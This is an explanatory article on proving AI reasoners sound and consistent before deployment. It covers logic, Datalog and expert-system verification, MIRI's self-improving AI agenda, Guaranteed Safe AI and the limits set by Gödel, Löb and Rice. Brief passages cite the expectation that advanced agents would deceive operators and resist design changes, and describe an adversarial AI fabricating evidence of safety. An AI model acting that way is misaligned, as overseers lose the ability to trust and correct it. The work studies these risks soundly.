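# Proving AI reasoning systems sound and consistent before they run

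## What does it mean to prove a reasoning system sound and consistent before it runs?

A reasoning system is a computer program that derives new statements from a starting set by applying fixed rules of inference. Engineers use such programs to look for errors in other software and to draw conclusions from large medical classifications. Because the rules are explicit, a mathematician can sometimes prove that the program is sound, meaning it never derives a falsehood from truths, and consistent, meaning it never asserts both a statement and its denial. An advance proof is one that someone completes before switching the system on, and it covers every conclusion the system could reach. One proposal for making an AI's beliefs trustworthy is to require an advance proof.

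A "belief" here is just a statement that the system stores or asserts. Teachers of artificial intelligence use the word in much the same way, sometimes in quotation marks, as in course slides from UMBC (2016), a university in Maryland. Some systems attach a probability to a statement ("rain tomorrow, 70%"), which also counts as a belief, although it is harder to call true or false.

### Languages, derivations and models

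A formal language consists of an alphabet and a grammar that determines whether any given string of symbols is a sentence. Each sentence has only one reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the English example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which can be read in two ways. In a formal language, the writer must place brackets to show which reading is meant.

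The system accepts some sentences, called axioms or premises, without proof. A rule of inference is a pattern that permits a new sentence when sentences of certain forms are already in the derivation. A derivation is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theory is a set of axioms and everything derivable from them.

A program can do all of this by matching patterns of symbols, without any notion of truth. An interpretation fixes what the symbols stand for and so makes each sentence true or false. If the basic statements of the language have no inner structure, an interpretation just assigns "true" or "false" to each of them. An interpretation that makes every sentence in a set true is called a model of that set.

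A theory is consistent if its axioms never lead to both a sentence and its negation. Soundness has two senses, which people confuse. Inference rules are sound if their conclusions are true in every interpretation where the premises are true. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which for an AI usually means true of the actual world. This requires true axioms as well as sound rules. Lecture notes from the University of Rochester illustrate the difference with the premises "Snoopy is a dog" and "if Snoopy is a dog, Snoopy has a tail". It is correct to infer from these that Snoopy has a tail, but if either premise is false, he may not have one.

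### A reasoner with five premises

Take a small reasoner that watches over a riverside path. It holds these premises:

1. It is raining.
2. The sluice is open.
3. If it is raining, the river is rising.
4. If the river is rising and the sluice is open, the meadow is flooding.
5. If the meadow is flooding, the path is not dry.

Programmers tend to call statements like 3, 4 and 5 "rules". "Conditionals" is a safer word, because these statements are premises and any of them could be false.

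The reasoner has a single rule of inference, modus ponens, in the slightly generalised form used by Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 5.2*: from "if A₁ and … and Aₘ, then B", together with each of A₁ to Aₘ, infer B. The program runs through the conditionals, adds whatever modus ponens permits, and starts over until a full pass adds nothing new. Computer scientists call this forward chaining. On the five premises it adds three beliefs:

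6. The river is rising (from 1 and 3).
7. The meadow is flooding (from 2, 4 and 6).
8. The path is not dry (from 5 and 7).

The claim to prove is that in any interpretation where all the premises are true, every line of every derivation is true too. The proof needs one fact about "if", which logicians define by a table:

| A | B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
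| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In any interpretation where the premises are true, every line of any derivation is also true. Line 1 is true because it has no lines before it and so must be a premise. For any later line k, we assume that lines 1 to k − 1 are true and show that line k is true as well. If line k is a premise, it is true. Otherwise, line k is a statement B that modus ponens derived from a conditional "if A then B" and its condition A, both on earlier lines (A may be several statements, each on its own line). Those earlier lines are true by assumption, and the only row of the table where both A and "if A then B" are true is the top one, where B is also true. So line k is true. Applying this argument to each line in turn, starting with line 2, shows that the whole derivation is true.

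The argument doesn't depend on anything about rain or sluices. It holds for ten million conditionals as well as for three, and for derivations that nobody will ever write out, so someone can finish it before the system runs.

The same induction works for reasoners in practical use. Datalog is a language of facts and conditionals with variables, such as "if there is an edge from x to y, there is a path from x to y". Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues carried out the proof for Datalog in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs that a computer checks step by step. Their induction is on the height of a proof tree instead of the line numbers used in the toy proof. The shortest trees are stored facts, and the root of a taller tree follows by a conditional from the roots of shorter trees, which the induction has already covered.

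Some richer logics have rules that let the reasoner assume a statement for the sake of argument and drop it later. A line inside such a sub-argument may be false even when every premise is true, so an induction showing that each line follows from the premises alone would fail. The University of Waterloo course notes *Soundness for Propositional Logic* fix this by proving instead that each line follows from the premises together with any assumptions still open at that point. No assumption is open at the last line, so it follows from the premises alone.

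Consistency follows from soundness, provided the five premises have a model. If the reasoner derived both a sentence and its negation, then by the soundness proof both would be true in that model, which is impossible. All five premises are true when it is raining, the sluice is open, the river is rising, the meadow is flooding, and the path is not dry, so a model exists and the reasoner cannot contradict itself.

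Soundness guarantees true conclusions only where the premises are true. Suppose the reasoner is given a sixth premise, "The path is dry", perhaps from a warden's outdated report. Modus ponens is still sound, but the reasoner now holds both that the path is dry and that it is not. No interpretation makes all six premises true, so the guarantee never applies.

In full classical logic, any sentence can be derived from a contradiction. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* can therefore treat "the theory fails to prove some sentence" as an equivalent definition of consistency. The toy reasoner has too few rules for that equivalence. Even with both beliefs about the path, it would never conclude that the sluice is shut. It is also too simple for the limits that Gödel found in 1931 to apply, because they concern theories strong enough to describe their own proofs.

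### One bad rule

Now add a second rule of inference: from "if A then B" and B, infer A. Logicians call this affirming the consequent.

The induction still works for premises and for lines that come from modus ponens, but it fails for a line k that the bad rule produced. The earlier lines include "If A then B" and B, both true by supposition, and the proof needs A to be true. But "if A then B" and B are both true in two rows of the table, the first and the third, and A is false in the third. No other proof can work, because the third row shows how to build a counterexample. If premise 1 is replaced with a gauge reading, "The river is rising", taken on a rainless April day when snow is melting upstream, conditional 3 is still true, but the bad rule yields "It is raining", which is false. If the premises also include the true statement "It is not raining", the reasoner contradicts itself, even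 though its premises have a model.

The rule can also be used for a long time without producing a false belief. On the original five premises, it derives "It is raining" from lines 3 and 6 and "The meadow is flooding" from lines 5 and 8, both of which were already there. Testing the faulty reasoner on those premises would reveal no false belief.

### Consistent and false

Suppose the reasoner is unchanged, with the original five premises and only modus ponens, but now the day is dry, the sluice is shut, the river is low and people are walking on the path. Its beliefs are still consistent, because the model that established their consistency is still a model, even though it doesn't describe that day. But both stored facts and all three conclusions are false. Only the conditionals are still true, by the bottom row of the table.

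Consistency is a weaker property than soundness. A sound theory is always consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be wrong about nearly everything it was built to describe. In *Soundness of Lean/CIC*, a forum thread on Lean's underlying logic, Ozdemir (2023) raised the concern that a system free of contradiction can still prove the wrong one of a statement and its negation. Mario Carneiro, whose thesis dealt with that logic, replied that consistency is more "self-contained". Soundness requires defining which of the two sentences is wrong, and that takes some account of what they mean.

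### Four things to prove

A reported proof that a reasoner is correct may concern its rules, its axioms, its program or its search. Proving one of these correct does not show that the other three are.

The induction above dealt with the rules, and for many logics computers can now do this part. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) describes a generator of logic problems that covers fifteen logics with 137 rules in total. When the generator loads a logic, an automated solver, z3, proves each of that logic's rules sound for every possible instance.

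Proving the rules sound does not show that the axioms are true. The course notes *More Logical Agents* say that if the stored statements are true in the real world, then so is anything a sound procedure derives from them. The accuracy of those statements depends on sensors and learning. In the textbook passage *Logic Entailment*, an agent exploring the cave of a monster called the wumpus has learned that wumpuses cause smells, but it could be wrong about February 29, when they take their baths. In the riverside reasoner, premise 1 is only as reliable as the rain sensor, and premise 3 is a claim about hydrology.

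The program that applies the rules may also fail to follow them. *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines* (Zhang, Wang and Rigger, 2024) reports 30 bugs found by testing four mature engines. Thirteen were logic bugs, which make an engine return a wrong answer without warning. In one case, the engine CozoDB had to find every point in a network from which a traveller can take two steps along the arrows. The network had an arrow from 0 to 1 and another from 1 back to itself, so the correct answer was 0 and 1, but CozoDB returned only 1. The error was in the code CozoDB uses to apply conditionals repeatedly, not in the rules or the facts.

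In many Datalog engines, a missing answer can lead to a false one. These engines allow "not" in their conditionals and treat "not P" as true when P is not among the facts derived, so failing to derive a true P can make them derive something false elsewhere. Gerlach (2026), in *The Chase in Lean*, observes that a main selling point of these engines is the simplicity of rule-based reasoning, which supposedly makes them trustworthy by nature, and that every complex optimisation adds parts that users have to trust.

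A reasoner that never derives anything is sound, so a user will also want to know that it finds the consequences it should. Logicians call a procedure complete if it can derive everything that follows from the premises. According to a theorem in Stanford CS221's *propositional modus ponens* lecture, modus ponens is enough to derive every basic statement that follows from conditionals without "not". A given program may still fail to derive some of these statements. *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (2026) notes that when an engine fails to build a proof of a fact, either the fact does not follow or the engine ran out of resources, and a user can't tell which from the outside.

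A search can also go on forever even if every step is sound. Gerlach gives a conditional of the form "if x stands in the relation to y, then y stands in that relation to something". If the relation is "is a child of" and the reasoner starts with one child and one parent, it adds a grandparent, a great-grandparent and so on without end.

In *Formal verification of a proof procedure for the description logic ALC*, Chaabani, Mezghiche and Strecker (2013) verified a reasoner for ALC, a logic for describing categories and the relations between them. They first proved that the abstract method is sound and complete and always finishes, then proved the same properties for an implementation that works on lists.

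### Proof, testing and checking in use

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. Each test checks only one case, so a bad rule can pass, as the faulty riverside reasoner shows. Zhang and colleagues made tests more effective by having the engine evaluate one conditional at a time, which disables the optimisations that span several conditionals. They then compared the answers with those of a normal run. An engine that passes every test may still fail on another input. Testers were still finding faults when *E Graph Based Metamorphic Testing for Datalog Engines* (2026) reported a new one in an engine called FlowLog.

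Testing has one advantage over proof in that it runs the actual program on an actual machine, whereas a proof concerns a mathematical description. For example, the soundness proof for Datalog's rules is correct, but it would never have exposed the bug in CozoDB.

When a system is checked in use, the reasoner produces a derivation with each conclusion, and a separate, much smaller program checks it line by line. For line 8 of the riverside example, the checker confirms that lines 5 and 7 appear earlier and that line 8 follows from them by modus ponens. If a derivation affirms the consequent, the checker stops at that line. Even if the reasoner has many bugs, a false conclusion can get through only if a premise is false or the checker is faulty. However, this method provides assurance one conclusion at a time, while the system is already running, and it does not reveal conclusions the reasoner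 missed. It also does not show that the system read its premises in correctly, which Tantow and colleagues place outside the scope of their own checker.

The checker is itself a program, so its correctness also has to be established. Tantow and colleagues did this in advance by proving in Lean that their checker accepts a proof tree exactly when the tree is valid. *Certify What You Plant* combines all three kinds of assurance. The solver proves the rules when the generator loads a logic, and a checker that shares no code with the generator then checks the proof attached to each problem. In a trial on 540 such proofs, the checker accepted them all and caught every invalidating error that the experimenters had planted. Because this trial was a test, it covers only the errors they planted.

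## Why demand the proof in advance?

The demand to check a reasoner before anyone relies on it began with expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying if-then rules collected from human experts. At first, developers judged these programs by running them on sample cases and looking at the answers. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* dates the shift to checking the rules themselves to 1982, when a group at Stanford wrote what most of the field regards as the first tool for doing so. Researchers worried about far more powerful AI later made a much stronger version of this demand, for different reasons.

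### Checking a cancer clinic's rules

The Stanford tool belonged to ONCOCIN, a program that advised physicians on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment programmes. Its builders called its conditionals "rules". One rule sets a drug at 75 percent of the previous dose if the last cycle was aborted and the patient's blood counts do not call for a reduction.

The checker described in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) sorted the rules into sets, each of which determined one quantity in one context, such as the dose of a particular drug within a particular combination of drugs. For each set, it made a table of every combination of the conditions in the rules and listed the rules that would apply to each combination. Two rules that applied in the same situation were in conflict if they gave different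 answers, and one of them was redundant if they gave the same answer. A combination with no rule suggested that the experts had forgotten something.

Their worked example has seven rules for the drug cytoxan. The rules depend on whether blood counts are low enough to call for a reduced dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation, which makes eight combinations. For a patient with low counts, in a later cycle, just after radiation, one rule gives the dose meant for acceptable counts and another gives a reduced dose. Two rules duplicate each other for a different combination. No rule covers patients with low counts who have not just had radiation.

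Because the table lists every case, a table without conflicts proves in advance that those rules cannot give two different doses to any patient the conditions describe. The proof assumes that the conditions are known with certainty, as they were in ONCOCIN, and that the program applies the rules as written, which the checker did not examine.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically while building the system. It found rules that the oncologist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and duplicates, most of which arose because someone had attached a rule to the wrong context. Some apparent gaps were harmless. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, they note that nobody needs a rule for pregnant men or alcoholic infants. An expert therefore had to review whatever the checker flagged.

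Advocates of advance proof wanted it partly for convenience, since a new expert system often could not run even a simple case until most of its rules were in place. They also thought that hundreds of test runs would rarely be enough to guarantee that a rule base had no errors.

### Reasoners that rewrite themselves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, considered a different kind of machine, an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own program. Each version would produce the next, so a mistake in one could carry over into all the later ones. Suppose that careful but informal reasoning gives 99.9 percent confidence in each rewrite, and that the failures are independent. The chance that a thousand rewrites all go well is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

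Proof seems to offer a way to keep risk from adding up over many rewrites. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes a 2005 message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. The argument needs the theory to be sound, not just consistent. Some risk also remains because all the rewrites rely on the same axioms and specification, and an error in either could make them all go wrong together.

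Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give a further reason to distrust tests, using an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when the stakes are high enough, extensive testing and a gut feeling are not enough, and designers need a formal understanding of why the system should work. However, a proof about the same simplified circuit would also have missed the radio.

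A system also can't judge a successor smarter than itself by predicting its actions in detail, because a system that could do that would already be as smart as the successor. It has to rely on general arguments instead. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls formal proof the best model of such arguments then available, although agents that use it run into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

### What MIRI did not claim

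MIRI claimed less for proofs than its reputation suggests. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, wrote the 2013 post to explain that proofs raise confidence but don't guarantee safety, because the specification may omit something important and the proof may contain a mistake. Staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" ("Friendly" was their word for safe and beneficial AI). One of them wrote in an online discussion that, as far as he could tell, MIRI had never claimed to be working on provably Friendly AI, and that it used logic mainly to build simple models for studying new problems. According to the 2015 report, real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

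Even so, the remaining demand was strong. A note added to MIRI's post in 2014 lists remarks by Yudkowsky that might have caused the confusion. In one, from 2008, he described a mind capable of provably correct changes to itself, and said he could see no other way to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser's summary was that an AI proved correct might work, and one not proved correct definitely wouldn't. The post supports the first claim but contains no argument for the second. According to the post, perhaps only the top layer of control in an early system could be proved correct.

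### A more capable adversary

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) considers an AI that is more capable than its overseers and either malicious or controlled by someone who is. Such an adversary will probably find any weakness in a system. It can also fabricate evidence that the system is safe, but it cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is.

Under their scheme, which they and others later developed as Guaranteed Safe AI, an AI may write programs and the accompanying proofs, but not the proof checker. Computer chips, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous equipment would not run without a valid proof. The programs would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would help to discover algorithms, and AI tools would then turn these into code.

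Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his better-known incompleteness theorems, to argue that proof is the only way. By this theorem, whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be derived from them. So if nobody can derive "this system is safe" from the axioms describing the system, those axioms have a model in which it is unsafe. Since computers have only finitely many states, the two infer that there must be a way to violate the safety property.

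That inference works only if the axioms describe the machine completely. If they leave something out, such as the initial contents of its memory, the unsafe model may be a machine that nobody built. If the description is complete and the machine is finite, checking every reachable state will in principle either find an unsafe one or prove that there is none. But 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the theorem does not guarantee a shorter proof than the one that lists them. Failing to find a proof is therefore no sign that the system has a flaw.

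### The case as an argument

Put together, these motives give the following argument:

1. A system's derived beliefs all come from its reasoner, so a flaw there can make any of them false.
2. Tests try only finitely many cases and can miss the flaw.
3. Some errors cannot be undone, so discovering the flaw in use may be too late.
4. People who do not trust the author of a proof can still check it.
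5. Therefore, someone should prove the reasoner sound and consistent before switching it on, and others should check the proof.

### How far a flaw spreads

In *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a 1989 report for NASA, Morell compares an expert system's stored knowledge to axioms and its inference engine, the program that applies the knowledge, to rules of inference. A fault in a custom-built engine may affect all processing, even if the knowledge is perfect. Morell thought off-the-shelf engines needed no verification. That looks too generous, because testers have since found wrong answers in mature Datalog engines.

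A flaw makes more beliefs unreliable in some systems than in others. The conflict in ONCOCIN concerned one drug for one kind of patient. The damage is greatest when the logic lets a reasoner derive any statement from a contradiction, or when a flawed reasoner must also approve its own replacement.

False premises can do as much harm as a faulty reasoning engine. Morell imagines a database of football players that lists Joe as both male and pregnant. A program cannot detect the contradiction until someone adds a rule that the two exclude each other. Even then, it cannot determine which entry is wrong. "Male" is wrong if Joe is Josephine Doolittle, and "pregnant" is wrong if Joe is the quarterback Joe Montana.

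### What tests miss

The number of possible inputs grows very quickly. If each finding in a diagnostic system can be present, absent or unknown, 25 findings allow 3²⁵ inputs, about 847 billion. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take 27 years.

Ordinary testing left errors behind. Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran a checker called COVER on five expert systems that their developers had already tested and delivered. COVER follows whole chains of if-then rules, whereas the ONCOCIN tool compared rules within a single table. One of the five systems, DISPLAN, planned health care for patients in Britain. One of its rules said that a homeless patient would not be going home, and another marked every category of home assessment, including "going home", as irrelevant for such a patient. DISPLAN could therefore derive both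 "no" and "irrelevant" for an entry that allows only one value. Preece (1998), in *Building the Right System Right*, reports 40 conflicts in DISPLAN, although not every anomaly of this kind is an error.

Testing did much better in an experiment at the University of Minnesota, which Preece also describes. Researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. Testers found 54 to 92 percent of them, depending on the method and the stage of development at which the faults were planted. A simple checker that compared rules in pairs found 19 to 38 percent. Preece cautions that the checker was very basic and that the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible with large systems.

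Even a better checker would miss some faults that a test can catch. If one rule prescribes the wrong dose and no other rule contradicts it, the rule will pass a consistency check, but a physician reviewing the output of a test run may notice the error. Because testing has limits, it makes sense to prove whatever properties someone can state precisely, but the rest still need testing.

### Errors that cannot be undone

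ONCOCIN advised physicians, who could reject a strange dose. Its rule checker was worth having even if every error could be corrected. Irreversible errors are a greater concern when a system acts on its beliefs without a person reviewing them first. Soares and Fallenstein expect that most goals would give a smarter-than-human agent reasons to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design. If they are right, people might be unable to fix a serious mistake once the agent is running.

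However, the same agenda treats mistakes in early AI systems as inevitable and includes a section on designs that tolerate them. The better these designs work, the less important it is to get everything right before the system runs.

High stakes also do not show that a proof provides the necessary confidence. Muehlhauser recalls that in 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only by factoring a large number, which mathematicians believe is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that breaking the system was much easier if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's proof had not accounted for that kind of attack.

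### Checking without trust

A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. A sceptic can read the code and run the checker without knowing who or what wrote the proof.

Proofs written for human readers offer less protection. According to MIRI's post, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The four-page proof contained an error that had gone unnoticed.

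Even with a formal proof, the sceptic has to decide whether the proven property is the right one. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications with help from AI, but no proof checker can assess that help, so the humans would have to trust it. An adversary might also tamper with the hardware that runs the checker, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

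Proofs are easy to check whether or not they come before the system runs. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept proofs checked in advance or while actions are under way, and a stranger can check a proof of a single conclusion just as well as a proof about the whole reasoner. Having the proof in advance matters most when a system cannot tolerate having a conclusion rejected at the moment it needs one, as with a controller that has a second to act and no fallback.

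## What do the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Rice rule out?

A short induction proved that the riverside reasoner could not contradict itself. The reasoner could not give that proof itself, because its language contains no sentences about derivations. A reasoner with enough arithmetic can state facts about its own proofs. But in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that such a reasoner, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that its proofs never go wrong. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 concerns whether one program can judge every other program.

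### Sentences about proofs

A sentence is a string of symbols, so a logician can give it a code number, much as a computer does when it stores text. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can have a code number too. Whether the number n codes a proof of a given sentence is then a question of arithmetic, and a program can answer it by decoding n and checking each step.

For a theory T, the provability statement □φ is the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Let ⊥ be an obvious falsehood, such as "0 is not equal to 0". Then ¬□⊥ is the arithmetic sentence "no number codes a proof of ⊥ in T", which expresses the consistency of T.

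Gödel's results need three hypotheses: a program can list T's axioms, T contains enough arithmetic, and T is consistent. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, contains enough. What the proofs use is a set of three derivability conditions, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays formulated in 1939 and Martin Löb later simplified. For all sentences A and B:

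- D1: If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because any proof of A has a code number, and T can confirm by arithmetic that this number codes a proof of A. D2 holds because a proof of "if A then B", followed by a proof of A, becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line by modus ponens, and T can prove that this always works. Proving D3 means carrying out the argument for D1 inside T, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

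The proofs also use the diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that its own code number has the property. If the property is "codes a sentence with no proof in T", the lemma gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G.

This gives the first incompleteness theorem. If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, which makes G true. If T is sound, it does not prove ¬G either, because ¬G is false. (A variant due to Barkley Rosser needs only consistency.)

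### Löb's theorem, line by line

The sentence □φ → φ, a reflection principle, means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts T accepts it for every φ, but Löb showed in 1955 that T proves it only when T already proves φ.

The derivation in *The Unprovability of Consistency* begins with the diagonal lemma, which gives a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → φ). T proves every line below.

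| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (□S → φ) | one half of the equivalence |
| 2 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | line 1 and D1 |
| 3 | □S → □(□S → φ) | line 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □S → □□S | D3 |
| 6 | □S → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □S → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | S | line 8 and the other half of the equivalence |
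| 10 | □S | line 9 and D1 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

The argument resembles an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. The sentence claims just this, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, but with provability in place of truth, the argument works only for those φ where line 7 is available.

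The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. In classical logic, ¬□⊥, the formal statement that T is consistent, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem T also proves ⊥. Hence a theory that meets the first two hypotheses and proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Suppose an AI's mathematical beliefs are everything that follows in PA from a stored list of premises, and it has a correct description of that list. It can then derive "1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from my beliefs" only if 1 + 1 = 3 does follow from them.

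A reasoner's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as evidence even if a consistent reasoner could produce one, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does more damage to the hope of justifying a strong theory from a weak one. Set theory can reproduce every theorem of PA, so if set theory cannot prove its own consistency, PA cannot prove set theory's consistency either. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but anyone who doubts set theory has even more reason to doubt the stronger theory.

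### Which reasoners the theorems cover

Any program with a fixed set of axioms meets the first hypothesis, but many useful reasoners do not meet the second. The riverside reasoner has no numbers, and a Datalog engine that works through a finite set of facts cannot express general claims about proofs. The verified reasoner for ALC always finishes with a correct answer, which would be impossible if its logic contained PA. Some theories about numbers do not meet the second hypothesis either. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every first-order statement about adding and multiplying real numbers. Incompleteness does not apply to this theory because it cannot define the set of whole numbers and so cannot encode proofs.

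Proof assistants such as Lean meet the first two hypotheses, and so does any AI that reasons in set theory or proves general theorems about programs. Whether they meet the third is the question at issue. Language models are a less clear case, because they have no list of axioms and nothing in their construction stops them from asserting a sentence and later its negation. When a language model writes proofs in Lean, the theorems apply to Lean's logic, regardless of how the model works.

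These theorems do not prevent someone other than the reasoner from proving it sound in advance. The proof for the riverside reasoner used an induction that the reasoner could not have carried out itself.

### A consistent theory that is wrong about itself

If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then adding the sentence "PA is inconsistent" as a new axiom produces another consistent theory. A contradiction in the enlarged theory would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

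But the new axiom is false. Every proof in PA is also a proof in the enlarged theory, so the enlarged theory proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥, but it also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that that number does not. It also refutes a reflection principle, because it proves both □⊥ and not-⊥.

Like the dry-day reasoner, an AI reasoning in the enlarged theory would be consistent but wrong, in this case about what programs do rather than about the weather. Suppose a controller searches through all proofs in PA and opens a valve if it finds a proof of ⊥. The valve will never open, but the AI would predict that it will, and a proof of the AI's consistency would not reveal the mistake.

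### True in all models

Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of the axioms has a proof. This does not mean that every safety property a system actually has can be proved. The same valve is a counterexample, because it stays shut but PA cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would also prove PA's consistency.

This is consistent with the completeness theorem, which implies that PA has a model in which the valve opens. Besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, this model contains extra "numbers" larger than all of them, and the search succeeds at a step numbered by one of these. No machine ever reaches such a step. The missing proof therefore reflects a peculiarity of the axioms, and knowing about it would not help an attacker open the valve.

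Some truths about programs are unprovable even though they don't involve a search for contradictions. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every consistent theory with listable axioms and some basic arithmetic has a limit L, and that the theory cannot prove of any particular string that it requires a program longer than L. For set theory and programs in Python, *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts L well under 10,000. Its example is a film of the whole observable universe for its first billion years, at atomic resolution. Surely no Python program under 10 kilobytes produces that film, but set theory cannot prove this even if it is true.

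If a machine is completely described and has a fixed amount of memory, all its true safety properties can be proved, although, as with the 300-bit memory, a proof may be far too long to write out. Programmers get short proofs by treating memory as unlimited and reasoning about numbers of any size, but then some true safety properties cannot be proved from the chosen axioms.

### No universal test of soundness

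Incompleteness is closely tied to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. So no sound theory with listable axioms can prove or disprove every statement of the form "this program stops", since otherwise a program could solve the halting problem by searching through the theory's proofs. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) introduces an essay by Sebastian Oberhoff that proves all of Gödel's incompleteness theorems directly in terms of computer programs.

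Rice's theorem extends Turing's result by showing that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property correctly for every program. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Has at most 100 lines" is easy to decide, but it isn't semantic because it depends on the program's text.

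Rice's theorem applies to soundness, as a direct construction shows. For any program M, one can build a reasoner that runs M one step at a time, asserts "0 = 0" after each step, and asserts "0 ≠ 0" if M ever stops. This reasoner is sound and consistent if M runs forever, and neither if M stops. A test for either property that worked on every reasoner would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

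Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must handle every program, including programs written to defeat it. It doesn't settle what anyone can prove about one particular program. Engineers don't have to certify arbitrary programs, so they can design the reasoner to make a proof feasible and discard any design for which it isn't.

Automatic checking also remains possible within limits. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* names two options: restrict the class of programs, or accept a verifier that never certifies a bad program but fails to certify some good ones. For instance, a checker could pass only reasoners whose rules all come from an approved list. It would turn away many sound reasoners that use rules not on the list, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

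### An accurate verifier and the people who trust it

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply this kind of self-reference to AI systems that answer questions or reply "don't know". They prove that no system can have all three of these properties:

- It is accurate if it never gives a false answer. Abstaining is allowed.
- It is trusted by a group of people if all of them assume that it is accurate.
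- It is human-level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to some case, the system has at least some chance of solving that case too.

Consider an AI system A that reads a program and classifies it as "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input, or "not well-behaved", or else abstains. The preprint, Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), sketches the argument for an A that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The program that defeats it takes three steps:

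1. Run A on this program's own text.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, return 0 and stop.

If A returned "well-behaved", the program would loop and the answer would be false. An accurate A must therefore return something else, and then the program stops. So anyone who assumes that A is accurate can work out that the program is well-behaved, although A can never return that answer.

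The full proof also covers systems that are randomised or sometimes run forever. It uses a program that takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T, which is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A examining P. If T is a genuine record that ends in "well-behaved", the program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise, it stops at once.

One lemma is that this program always halts if A is accurate. Checking the trace takes finitely many steps, so only running P could go on forever. The program runs P only if A has classified P as well-behaved, and an accurate A does that only when P halts.

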